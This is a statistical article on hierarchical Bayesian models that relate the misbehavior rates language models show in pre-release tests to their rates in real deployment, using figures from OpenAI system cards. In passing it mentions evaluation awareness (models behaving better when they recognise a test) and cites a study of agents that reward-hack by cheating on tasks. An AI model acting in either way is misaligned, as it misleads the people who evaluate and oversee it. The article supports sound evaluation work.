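# Hierarchical models linking evaluation-suite and deployment misbehavior rates

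## Why test rates and field rates differ

AI developers measure how often a model breaks their rules on test prompts before release, and again in a sample of real conversations after release. The two rates can differ greatly. A hierarchical model is a statistical method for connecting them. It treats the ratio between the two rates as varying from behavior to behavior around an average. Analysts estimate the average and the variation from behaviors measured in both settings, then use these estimates to predict deployment rates that haven't been observed yet.

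GPT-5.4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2026, is an example. OpenAI keeps sets of real user prompts, called Challenging Prompts, that caused misbehavior in earlier models. On the set for hateful content, GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer 5.7% of the time, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that later model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in 39 of every 100,000 model replies (0.039%) in ChatGPT traffic.

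A developer who used the test result as a forecast would have expected 5,700 hateful replies per 100,000, about 146 times the actual number. Developers can infer very little about the deployment rate from the test rate alone. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the Challenging Prompts for that category, three times the figure for hate, but in deployment it did so on 13.7 turns per 100,000, about a third of the figure for hate.

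The *laboratory rate* of a behavior is how often it occurs per trial in tests before release (x events in n trials). The *field rate* is how often it occurs per unit of real use (y events in N units). A *pair* consists of the laboratory rate and the field rate for one behavior of one model. The *transfer factor* of a pair is the field rate divided by the laboratory rate. For hate and GPT-5.4, it is 0.00039 / 0.057, or 0.0068.

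The transfer factor depends on the test as much as on the model. In OpenAI's second method, *deployment simulation*, the company replays past user conversations with an unreleased model and counts the misbehavior in the new replies. For hate and GPT-5.4, the simulation gave 25.1 per 100,000, so the transfer factor from that test to the field is about 1.6, much closer to 1 than the other test's 0.0068. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit, as OpenAI has run it so far, at about one event in 200,000 messages. For rarer behavior, developers still depend on prompts that provoke it on purpose, and they need a way to estimate the ordinary rate from the provoked one.

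### Matching the units

Dividing one rate by another makes sense only if both count the same kind of unit. The two hate rates do, because the test scores the model's final reply to a prompt, and the language models that Williams and colleagues used to grade real traffic labeled only the last assistant turn of each conversation.

Changing the unit of analysis changes the factor, even if the model stays the same. Suppose every conversation has ten replies and 39 in 100,000 replies are hateful. If the hateful replies occur at random, about 390 in 100,000 conversations contain at least one. If every affected conversation has ten hateful replies, only 39 do. The factor per conversation could therefore be anywhere from one to ten times the factor per reply, and we would need data on clustering to determine it.

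OpenAI's tests do not all score the same unit. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes standard tests that score the final reply, and simulated long conversations about mental health and self-harm in which graders check every reply. The choice of unit can make a large difference to the result. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response.

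The natural unit for agents, which carry out long jobs using software tools, is the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex. One such task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so a rate per task is very different from a rate per turn.

### Where the gap comes from

Even when the units match, several things push the factor away from 1. For the hate pair, the largest is probably the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the Challenging Prompts around cases that its existing models were still handling badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning. In one test, for gender bias, OpenAI corrects for difficulty itself. It uses more than 600 prompts chosen to be about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, then divides the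 result by 10 to estimate bias in typical use, which amounts to fixing a transfer factor of 0.1 in advance. The factor for hate is about fifteen times smaller. Although it concerns a different behavior and a different test, the difference suggests that a round number is a poor substitute for a measurement.

Users and tools also differ between testing and deployment. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan argues that a released model is used in a much wider range of circumstances than any laboratory can offer. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with stand-in tools that return synthetic answers, so the tests never include the delays, lasting side effects and faults of the bank's real back-end systems.

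*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or stated belief that it is being tested, can have the opposite effect. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its laboratory rate is lower and its factor is therefore higher. This probably matters less for Challenging Prompts, which come from real traffic, than for invented scenarios.

Grading errors also make the two rates differ. The *detection probability* is the chance that a misbehavior in the field is recorded. If it is 0.7, the recorded field rate is 30% below the true rate. Graders also flag behavior that is allowed. GPT-5.5 scored worse than GPT-5.4 on the hate test, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow such translations.

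Finally, users often get a slightly different system from the one the developer tested. OpenAI runs the Challenging Prompts on the bare model, without the additional safeguards used in production, and it revises system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) while a model is in use. Test results for the same model also change between reports. GPT-5.2 failed 2.1% of the hate prompts in the figures that Williams and colleagues took from the GPT-5.4 card, but its score in the GPT-5.5 card, seven weeks later, implies a failure rate of 7.3%. OpenAI cautions that scores for older models come from their latest versions and that the tests vary somewhat. With a field rate of 17.8 per 100,000 turns, the transfer factor for GPT-5.2 is 1/118 using the earlier figure and 1/410 using the later one.

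These causes multiply. If test prompts are 200 times as likely as ordinary ones to provoke hate, the model misbehaves twice as often when it does not suspect a test, and graders catch every case in the test but only 70% in the field, the combined factor is 1/200 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.007, almost exactly the factor in the hate pair. These three inputs are invented, and many other combinations would fit equally well, because a pair determines only the product. Because the causes multiply, analysts work with the natural logarithm of the factor, written δ, which is −4.98 for the hate pair. On that scale the causes add up, and an estimate of twice the true factor is as wrong as an estimate of half of it.

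### Counts, priors and pooling

The 39 per 100,000 is itself an estimate. If events occur independently, the standard deviation of a count is about the square root of its expected value. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. In a sample of that size, 39 per 100,000 comes to 273 events, give or take 17, an error of 6%. In a sample of 10,000, it would come to about 4 events, give or take 2, an error of 50%. Precision depends on the number of events, and even a large sample may contain very few if the behavior is rare.

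Bayesian statistics handles small counts by attaching a probability distribution to the unknown rate. The *prior* is the distribution before the data come in, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. Williams and colleagues used a standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, for the rates in their forecasts. With K events in N trials, it gives a posterior mean of (K + ½) / (N + 1), which is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to the data. For four events in 10,000 turns, the mean is 45 per 100,000 and the 95% *credible interval* is roughly 14 to 95, meaning that the true rate lies in that range with 95% posterior probability. If there are no events in 10,000 turns, the mean is 5 per 100,000 and the rate is below 19 with 95% probability.

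The half event is needed because some test rates are zero. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but in use it misbehaved in that way on 11.4 turns per 100,000. A plain ratio of the field rate to the test rate would have zero in the denominator.

In a hypothetical example, a model shows some behavior on 5% of test prompts, and the test is large enough that its error can be ignored. The behavior occurs 4 times in the first 10,000 turns of use, so the estimated transfer factor is 0.0004 / 0.05 = 0.008. A dozen other behaviors, each with hundreds of field events, have factors centered on 0.002. The developer has to decide which factor to use for the first behavior.

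One option, called *no pooling*, is to ignore the other twelve. It predicts 40 events in the next 100,000 turns, with all the uncertainty of a count of 4. Williams and colleagues did something similar as a baseline for their simulation. For each category, they used data from three earlier models to fit a separate line, on logarithmic scales, predicting field rates from Challenging Prompts results. Each line has two coefficients, so with only three points the noise barely averages out. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 events per 100,000, but the field rate was 11.4.

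*Complete pooling*, the opposite extreme, assumes one factor for every behavior. The dozen well-measured behaviors largely determine this factor, which comes out near 0.002, and the prediction falls to 10 events per 100,000 turns. At that rate, the first 10,000 turns should have produced one event. Four or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the developer has some reason to think this behavior differs from the others.

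*Partial pooling* estimates each pair's factor as a compromise between its own data and the average of all pairs. The *average log factor*, μ, is the mean of δ over the population of pairs (here the logarithm of 0.002, about −6.2). The *between-pair spread*, τ, is the standard deviation of δ over pairs, excluding counting error. With four events, the counting error in δ is about 0.5. If τ is also 0.5, the behavior's own data and the average get equal weight. The factor is then 0.004, halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, and the prediction is 20 events. The estimate would stay close to 0.002 if the twelve factors were nearly identical, and close to 0.008 if they were scattered over several orders of magnitude. With 400 events in a million turns instead of 4 in 10,000, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the behavior's own data.

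A developer mostly wants a forecast before release, when there is no field count and the forecast has to rely on the other pairs. τ then matters most. For a laboratory rate of 5%, an average factor of 0.002 and a τ of 0.5, the field rate lies between about 4 and 27 per 100,000 with 95% probability, even if μ and τ are known exactly. With a τ of 2, the range is 0.2 to 500 per 100,000, which would be too wide to be useful for most decisions.

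This borrowing assumes that the pairs are *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known beforehand gives reason to expect one factor to be larger than another. This is a strong assumption, because a team may search harder for provoking prompts when a behavior is rare. The factors for rare behaviors will then tend to be smaller, and an average over common behaviors will give too high a forecast for the rare ones, which simulation cannot reach.

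The usefulness of a hierarchical model to an AI developer therefore depends on how much field data is needed to estimate the transfer factor precisely, in events per pair and in number of pairs. It also depends on how much the answer relies on assumptions about the link that cannot be checked against the data, such as exchangeability. Part of the first question can be answered by calculation, but the AI evidence on the rest is thin. The rates that OpenAI published in 2026 cover nine kinds of disallowed content in four successive models from one company, and nobody appears to have published a hierarchical model that links laboratory and field rates of AI misbehavior. Other fields have worked on similar problems for longer. Defense analysts have combined developmental and operational tests of military vehicles, toxicologists have extrapolated results from animals to humans, and medical statisticians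 have worked out when data from one trial can be used in analyzing another.

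## The model: two rates joined by a transfer factor

The hierarchical model has five lines. For pair i they are:

```
xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)
yᵢ ~ Binomial(Nᵢ, qᵢ)
log qᵢ = log pᵢ + δᵢ
δᵢ ~ Normal(mean μ, standard deviation τ)
μ, τ ~ priors
```

The sign ~ means the quantity on the left follows the distribution on the right. In the first line, a test of nᵢ trials produces xᵢ events, and pᵢ is the true laboratory rate, which nobody observes directly. The second line describes Nᵢ units of real use in the same way, with qᵢ as the true field rate. A Poisson distribution with mean Nᵢqᵢ could replace the second binomial, and is the natural choice when use is measured in hours rather than replies. The choice hardly matters for rare behavior. At 39 events per 100,000 turns, the two variances differ by 0.04%.

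Both lines assume independent trials, which is reasonable when a test runs each prompt once but not when it runs the same prompt many times. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while building *HiBayES*, a framework for analyzing AI tests at the UK AI Security Institute. They ran several models ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so ten attempts carried little more information than one. To account for this, they used a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate.

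The third line defines δᵢ, the log of the transfer factor. The line has no error term because δᵢ includes everything that separates the two true rates. It allows qᵢ to exceed 1, but at a laboratory rate of 5% that would require a transfer factor above 20. The factors for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are nearer 1/100, so the flaw is harmless here. For common behavior, analysts replace the logarithm with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every rate between 0 and 1. The two scales differ by only 0.05 at a rate of 5% and 0.22 at 20%.

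The fourth line makes the model hierarchical by drawing the log factors of all pairs from one normal distribution. The analyst estimates the mean and standard deviation of this distribution along with the individual factors. The last line gives priors for μ and τ. The laboratory rates also need a prior, and the Jeffreys prior is usually adequate.

### From one common factor to no link

If τ is 0, every pair has the same factor, e^μ, so the field rate is a fixed multiple of the laboratory rate. This is complete pooling, and OpenAI's division by ten in its gender-bias test is an example.

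As τ grows, the fourth line constrains δᵢ less, until the laboratory rate carries no information about the field rate. The estimate for a pair with field data then depends only on that pair's own count, and the model gives no useful forecast for a behavior without field data. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) describes the same two extremes in medical meta-analysis, where statisticians use nearly the same equations to combine clinical trials. All trials estimate a single number when τ is 0, and as τ becomes very large, data from the other trials add almost nothing to the estimate for any one trial.

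The model also contains an assumption that no value of τ can relax. It makes the field rate proportional to the laboratory rate, apart from scatter, so halving one halves the other. A more general version has a free slope:

log qᵢ = α log pᵢ + β + εᵢ

where εᵢ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Leaving εᵢ aside, the transfer factor is now e^β × pᵢ^(α − 1), which depends on the laboratory rate unless α = 1. If α is 0.5, a tenfold drop in the laboratory rate goes with only a 3.2-fold drop in the field rate. If α is 0, the laboratory rate is useless for forecasting, but not in the same way as when τ is very large. A developer could still forecast well if α were 0 and τ small, because all behaviors would then have about the same field rate.

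The slope matters most for extrapolation. If two lines with α = 1 and α = 0.5 agree at a laboratory rate of 5%, their forecasts differ by a factor of ten at a laboratory rate of 0.05%.

There is some reason to expect α to be below 1 across behaviors. If a team collects difficult prompts for each behavior until the model fails on about a tenth of them, the laboratory rates will all be near 10%, for common and rare behaviors alike. Those rates will mostly reflect when the team stopped searching.

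Williams and colleagues did not constrain the slopes of their baseline lines. Refitting four of the lines to the rounded rates in the paper gives slopes of about 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing, 0.2 for hate, −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content. A negative slope implies that a model that does worse on the test will do better in use. The true slopes are unlikely to differ this much between similar categories. A hierarchical version would treat the slopes as coming from a common distribution and pull the extreme ones toward the average.

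Least squares also tends to estimate α too close to 0, because random error in the observed laboratory rates flattens the fitted line. The full model avoids this bias because it applies the slope to the true rate pᵢ and models the error in xᵢ with a binomial distribution.

### How much weight a pair's own data get

Suppose the analyst already knows μ and τ. A pair's own estimate of δᵢ is its observed log ratio:

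dᵢ = log(yᵢ / Nᵢ) − log(xᵢ / nᵢ)

To see how accurate it is, recall that the standard deviation of a count y is about √y. The relative error is therefore about 1/√y, and a small relative error in a number is an equal absolute error in its logarithm. So the variance of log yᵢ is about 1/yᵢ and that of log xᵢ about 1/xᵢ. The two errors are independent, which means that their variances add:

sᵢ² ≈ 1/xᵢ + 1/yᵢ

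The analyst now has two pieces of information about δᵢ. One is dᵢ, with variance sᵢ², and the other is the population mean μ, from which individual pairs deviate with variance τ². Bayes' rule multiplies the two normal densities. Their product is again a normal density, and its mean weights each piece by the inverse of its variance:

estimate of δᵢ = w dᵢ + (1 − w) μ, with w = (1/sᵢ²) / (1/sᵢ² + 1/τ²) = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

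The posterior variance is w sᵢ², which is always below sᵢ². Pooling therefore narrows the interval as well as moving the estimate.

Two invented pairs come from a population with an average factor of 0.004 (μ = −5.52) and τ = 1. The first has few events, with 6 in 300 test prompts and 3 in 100,000 turns of use. Dividing its deployment rate by its test rate of 2% gives a factor of 0.0015, so dᵢ is −6.50. The variance of dᵢ is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5, so its weight is 1 / 1.5, or two thirds. The pooled estimate is ⅔ × (−6.50) + ⅓ × (−5.52) = −6.18, a factor of 0.0021. Its posterior standard deviation is √(⅔ × 0.5) = 0.58, which gives a 95% interval for the factor of 0.0007 to 0.0064. Without pooling, the interval would be 0.0004 to 0.006.

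The second pair has 150 events in 3,000 test prompts and 600 in a million turns. Its own factor is 0.012. The variance is 1/150 + 1/600 = 0.0083, the weight is 0.99, and the pooled factor is 0.0119. The population average hardly affects the pooled factor, although this pair's own factor is slightly farther from that average than the first pair's.

| τ | Weight, few events | Factor, few events | Weight, many events | Factor, many events |
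|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.0034 | 0.92 | 0.0109 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.0021 | 0.99 | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.0016 | 1.00 | 0.0120 |

The sparse pair's factor depends heavily on τ over a plausible range, but the other pair's factor does not as long as τ is well above 0. *Hierarchical Bayes Linear Models for Meta-Analysis* (DuMouchel, 1994) introduced the trace plot, a graph that shows the role of τ in an analysis. Including one is a good habit when there are few pairs, because readers can see which conclusions would hold under a different τ.

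The analyst also has to estimate μ and τ. With the unknown δᵢ averaged out, the observed ratio dᵢ is normal with mean μ and variance sᵢ² + τ². Any scatter in the observed ratios beyond what their counting errors explain is evidence about τ. The best estimate of μ is an average of the dᵢ with weights 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²). The larger of the two pairs above would get 98% of the weight if τ were 0, but only 60% if τ were 1. Its weight is lower when τ is 1 because even a perfectly measured pair is only one draw from a wide population.

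The model estimates the sparse pair's field rate at 3.7 per 100,000. Multiplying the observed laboratory rate of 2% by the pooled factor of 0.0021 gives 4.2 per 100,000, but this mistakenly treats the 2% as exact. The low field count is evidence that the 2% is somewhat too high. For the field rate, the weight on the pair's own field count is (τ² + 1/xᵢ) / (τ² + 1/xᵢ + 1/yᵢ), which is 0.78 here rather than two thirds. The two weights agree only when the test is so large that 1/xᵢ is negligible.

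### Zero counts

The formula for w fails when either count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and 1/0 is infinite, so the estimate is infinite and has zero weight. The approximation is already poor at counts of one or two, where the error in the logarithm is large and lopsided.

The full likelihood can handle zero counts because it never takes the logarithm of a count. The probability of seeing no events in N units is (1 − q)^N, or about e^(−Nq), which is close to 1 when q is well below 1/N and close to 0 when q is well above it. Observing no events in deployment therefore rules out large transfer factors but not small ones, and the distribution of δ over the other pairs determines how small the estimate becomes.

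In the population from the last example, a behavior with a well-measured laboratory rate of 2% should produce 0.8 events in 10,000 turns at the average factor of 0.004. If none occurs, the posterior for δ peaks at a factor of 0.0025, not far below the average. If none occurs in 100,000 turns, where the average factor implies eight events, it peaks at 0.0008. A common shortcut is to add half an event to the count and use the normal formula anyway. This gives 0.0034 in the first case and 0.0016 in the second, which is twice the posterior peak.

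A zero in the laboratory, by contrast, sets a lower limit on the transfer factor. GPT-5.4, for example, had no laboratory failures for non-violent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues smoothed this zero with the Jeffreys prior before applying their line, and working backward from their forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 suggests a test of roughly 300 prompts. With no failures in 300 prompts, the true laboratory rate is below about 0.6% with 95% probability. Given the field rate of 11.4 per 100,000, the transfer factor is probably above 0.019, nearly three times the factor for hate.

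But even at 0.6%, the line would have forecast only about 2 per 100,000, so the zero explains only part of the error. The forecast was also a single number that didn't allow for scatter around the line.

For extremism, all three earlier models had zero failures on the test, so the test results contained no information about a slope. The line predicted a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but the field rate was 4.6. In a hierarchical model, this category would have borrowed its slope from the other categories and had a wide interval.

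If both counts are zero, the pair gives almost no information about δ, and meta-analysts often leave such cases out. In its meta-analysis of log odds ratios, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on their tasks, dropped every experimental unit that had no cheaters in either condition. Its primary estimate came from a logistic mixed model, a hierarchical model fitted to each agent's outcome, which doesn't need a log ratio for each unit.

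### Separate parts for behavior and release

So far the model has treated every pair as a separate draw. But pairs share behaviors and they share models. The nine kinds of disallowed content in four GPT-5 releases make 36 pairs, and the hate pair for GPT-5.4 has something in common with the hate pair for GPT-5.2 and with the violence pair for GPT-5.4. A better model splits δ into parts:

δ = μ + a + r + e

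Here a depends only on the behavior, r depends only on the release, and e is their interaction, specific to each behavior in each release. Each term has a normal distribution with mean 0 and its own standard deviation, τₐ, τᵣ or τₑ. The total variance is τ² = τₐ² + τᵣ² + τₑ².

The source of uncertainty depends on the forecast. For a new model and a familiar behavior, the analyst has already learned a from earlier releases, so the uncertainty comes from r and e. For a new behavior in a model already in use, the analyst has learned r from other behaviors, so the uncertainty comes from a and e. Suppose τₐ is 0.9, τᵣ is 0.2 and τₑ is 0.4. If the analyst knows the other parts exactly, a forecast for a new model is accurate to within a factor of 2.4 either way with 95% probability, and a forecast for a new behavior to within a factor of 6.9. A single τ of about 1 would give a factor of roughly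 7 for both, which is far too pessimistic for a new model.

If these numbers were roughly right, most of the accuracy would come from knowing a, so developers would benefit from keeping their test for each behavior fixed between releases. A revised test set or a new grader changes the laboratory rate without changing the field rate. The model assigns this change to r if it affects all behaviors and to e if it affects only one.

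The release part, r, also lets the analyst use data on common behaviors to adjust forecasts for rare ones, which the single-τ model does not allow. In the first weeks after a launch, common behaviors may already have hundreds of field events while rare ones have none. If the common behaviors all transfer at a higher rate than they did in earlier releases, r is probably high, and the analyst can raise the forecasts for the rare ones in the same release.

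*DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, uses the same structure. It splits differences in accuracy into a language effect, a language-model interaction, and a language-benchmark interaction. Many of its language-benchmark combinations contain a single trial, which it gives as one reason for choosing a hierarchical model. Paired rates are similarly sparse. Each behavior has one pair per release, so e absorbs whatever was unusual about that pair.

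The equation can also include known characteristics of a pair. DuMouchel analyzed nine studies of indoor air pollution and respiratory illness in children, first ignoring differences in design and then using them to explain differences in the results. An AI developer could include whether the prompts came from real traffic or whether the test measured tool use. Pairs then need to be exchangeable only after allowing for these characteristics, an assumption that is easier to defend. Medical statisticians have also devised priors that discount older data, which would suit pairs from early releases.

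### Choosing a prior for τ

The prior for τ hardly matters when there are dozens of well-measured pairs, but it can largely determine the forecast for a new behavior when there are only five. Similarly, with four releases, the estimate of τᵣ is based on only four values.

No dataset can rule out a τ of 0, because counting error could in principle have caused even large differences among the observed ratios. The likelihood therefore levels off at a positive value as τ approaches 0, so a prior with a spike near 0 produces a spike there in the posterior as well.

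Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, showed that a popular default prior had this fault. The default was an inverse-gamma(ε, ε) distribution for τ², equivalent to a gamma distribution for 1/τ², with ε set to a small number such as 0.001. Analysts chose it because it seemed too diffuse to influence the result. On the scale of τ, however, it has a sharp peak close to 0, and the posterior depends on ε no matter how small ε is.

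Gelman used data on how coaching programs at eight schools affected scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. With a uniform prior on τ, the data supported any spread between schools from 0 to about 20 points, with a slight tail beyond. With the inverse-gamma prior, the posterior was concentrated near 0 at ε = 0.001 and reproduced the prior at ε = 1. Underestimating τ would be the worse error for a developer, because it pools the factors too strongly and makes the interval for a new behavior too narrow. Röver and colleagues also regard overestimating τ as less harmful, within reason.

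A uniform prior on τ works poorly with few groups. When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the posterior for τ had a long tail of unrealistically large values, and with one or two groups the posterior is not a proper distribution. He recommends the uniform prior when there are at least about five groups. For fewer, he suggests the half-t family, starting with the half-Cauchy, which is the positive half of a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. The analyst sets its scale somewhat above the largest τ expected. In the three-school example, a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points removed most of the unrealistic tail without restricting the lower values.

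Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default. A later simulation study, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), supports the half-t family less strongly. In most settings, half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation. But inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals that contained the true value about as often. The study also compared informative versions of both families, so the case against the inverse-gamma applies mainly to its supposedly uninformative settings.

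Röver and colleagues focus on the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal curve. They advise working out what a prior implies for the ratios themselves. The table does this for four priors, before any data from the pairs are used. The last column gives the range that contains a single pair's transfer factor with 95% probability, as a multiple of the median factor.

| Prior for τ | τ is below this with 95% probability | Range of a pair's factor |
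|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.34 to 3.0 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.96 | 0.11 to 8.9 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 3.92 | 0.013 to 79 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 12.7 | 0.00004 to 24,000 |

For odds ratios in medicine, a scale of 0.5 roughly matches the spread in published meta-analyses. That is probably too small for transfer factors from adversarial tests. In GPT-5.4, the factor for hate is about eight times the factor for violence. If τ were 0.5, the factors for two random pairs would differ by that much only about once in 400 times. Hate and violence were not chosen at random, so the true odds are less extreme, but a scale of 1 seems a more sensible starting point.

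The half-Cauchy is harder to justify on this scale. Gelman argues for it because its gently sloping tail lets the data dominate when they support a large τ, whereas a half-normal's tail falls quickly. But three or four pairs provide too little data to cut back the half-Cauchy's tail, which includes factors thousands of times the median. A developer who finds 10% of test replies unsafe knows without further data that the field rate cannot be 24,000 times a typical value. For small sets of pairs, a half-normal looks better, with a scale of 1 rather than 2.

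Separate standard deviations for behavior, release and interaction each need a prior. Gelman suggests giving them a common half-Cauchy distribution and estimating its scale from the data. When he tried this on an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, the typical estimates changed little, but the upper ends of the intervals fell a great deal. The gain would be smaller here because three standard deviations provide less information about the scale than nine.

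### What existing models of AI tests include

Researchers already use much of this structure to analyze AI tests. HiBayES treats the number of correct answers as binomial, and the logit of the success rate includes terms for the model, domain and subdomain, with partial pooling at each level. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions.

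Their prior for the spread between the two domains was a half-normal with a scale of only 0.1, but the 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers were enough data to outweigh it. Using the same prior on transfer factors would be a mistake, because it would pull the estimate for a pair with three field events almost all the way to the average.

Other studies choose wider priors. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), which tested 72 separately trained language models on grammar, used half-normal scales of 1.0 for differences between test items and 0.5 for differences between training runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared performance on five laboratory tasks between people with a language model and people with only the internet. It fitted the tasks both separately and with partial pooling, then chose the pooled version by cross-validation,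 which scores each version on observations left out of the fit. A developer with enough pairs could do the same by leaving out one behavior at a time and checking how well the model forecasts that behavior's field rate.

None of these models includes a field rate. Luettgau and colleagues list predicting behavior in deployment as a goal, but their examples all use benchmark results, and the *HiBayES* software takes as input the logs from Inspect, the Institute's program for running tests.

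The closest thing to an established term in the field is the "operational profile", the distribution of tasks that users bring to a system. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term from software engineering. The paper's model estimates a failure rate for each kind of task, then weights these rates by the profile to get the reliability a user would experience. If users ask for Python code three times as often as for C++, the Python failure rate gets three times the weight.

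This corrects for one cause of the gap between benchmark and deployment failure rates, the mix of tasks. Within each kind of task, the model assumes the two rates are equal, which means δ = 0. That may be reasonable for ordinary coding questions, but it would be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them.

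## How much deployment data the ratio requires

A developer may want to know the transfer factor of one behavior, the average and spread of the factors across behaviors, or the likely field rate of a behavior with no field data. Estimating a single factor takes a few dozen events. Estimating the spread takes about twenty behaviors, however much traffic each one has. A forecast for a new behavior will have some error no matter how much data there is on other behaviors. Numbers without a named source are calculated from the model's equations, not measured.

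### The factor for one behavior

The log of an observed factor has a variance of about 1/x + 1/y, where x is the number of laboratory events and y the number of field events. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. To know the factor to within a multiple of F, a developer therefore needs

1.96 × √(1/x + 1/y) ≤ log F

For F = 2, the variance can be at most (0.693 / 1.96)² = 0.125. Two equal counts meet this limit at 16 events each.

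| Accuracy of the factor | Events needed on each side | Field events needed if the test is very large |
|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 47 | 24 |
| Within a factor of 1.25 | 155 | 78 |

A large count of test or field events can make up for a small count of the other, but only up to a point. With ten test events, the developer needs 40 field events to estimate the ratio within a factor of 2. With eight, no amount of traffic is enough, because the test count alone contributes 1/8, which is all the variance that this precision allows. This is a real risk for well-trained models, which fail few tests. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of the Challenging Prompts for self-harm, and at that rate a developer would need about 1,200 different prompts to get 16 failures. Still, test prompts are usually easier to get than field events.

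At a field rate of 10 events per 100,000 units of use, it takes about 160,000 units on average to see 16 events, and at 1 per million it takes 16 million. A developer who wants a 90% chance of seeing at least 16 events needs enough use to expect about 21, which is about 213,000 units at the higher rate.

Williams and colleagues sampled about 200,000 conversations for each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A sample of that size yields 16 events only for behaviors with rates above 8 per 100,000. For GPT-5.2, the self-harm rate of 5.0 per 100,000 implies about ten events, and the extremism rate of 0.8 implies about two. The sample of 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 lowered the threshold to 2.3 per 100,000, and the rates for all nine kinds of disallowed content were above it.

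The amount of deployment data required is inversely proportional to the share of misbehavior that graders detect. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, recording 16 events requires 160,000 units if graders detect all the misbehavior, 229,000 if they detect 70%, and 1.6 million if they detect 10%.

That much data is enough only if the developer knows the detection probability. If the probability is uncertain, its error adds variance to the log of the transfer factor, and more traffic doesn't reduce it. A developer who knows the detection probability only to within a factor of 2 cannot know the true transfer factor any better than that. Testing the grader on known cases greatly reduces this error. If it catches 35 out of 50, the added variance is only 0.009, and the developer needs 18 events on each side instead of 16. Finding 50 cases without using the grader is hard, because at a rate of 10 per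 100,000 turns, people would have to read half a million random turns. Planted examples take less work to obtain but may be easier to catch than real ones. False alarms are less of a problem, since someone can read the few turns that the grader flagged.

The formula also assumes independent events. If every user who gets a bad reply gets five of them, 80 recorded events carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. Grading one reply per conversation, as Williams and colleagues did, removes dependence within a conversation, though the same user may still appear in several.

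Screening can reduce the number of turns graders need to read. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of turns, and these contain 80% of the misbehavior. Graders can read a larger share of the flagged turns, and the analyst can then correct for the oversampling. With the best split between flagged and unflagged turns, reading about 65,000 turns gives roughly the same accuracy as reading 160,000 random ones. The estimate is rough because graders would expect to find only about one event among the unflagged turns, which account for most of the remaining error. Williams and colleagues suggest similar skewed sampling for future deployment simulations, to find rarer failures.

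### When there are no field events

If the field rate is q, the chance of seeing no events in N units falls to 5% when Nq = 3. If a developer sees no events in N units, the rate is therefore below 3/N with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. If each event is detected with probability d, the limit becomes 3/(dN).

Dividing this limit by the laboratory rate gives a limit on the transfer factor. If a model shows a behavior on 5% of test prompts and never in 100,000 turns of use, the upper limit on the field rate is 3 per 100,000, so the upper limit on the factor is 0.0006. In Bayesian terms, the 3/N limit corresponds to a uniform prior on the rate. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near zero and gives a limit of 1.9/N.

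To show that a behavior occurs less than once per million turns, a developer needs three million turns without an event. Many acceptable models would fail this test. A model whose true rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing, and one whose true rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance. Fewer acceptable models would fail if the test allowed one event in 4.7 million turns, or two in 6.3 million.

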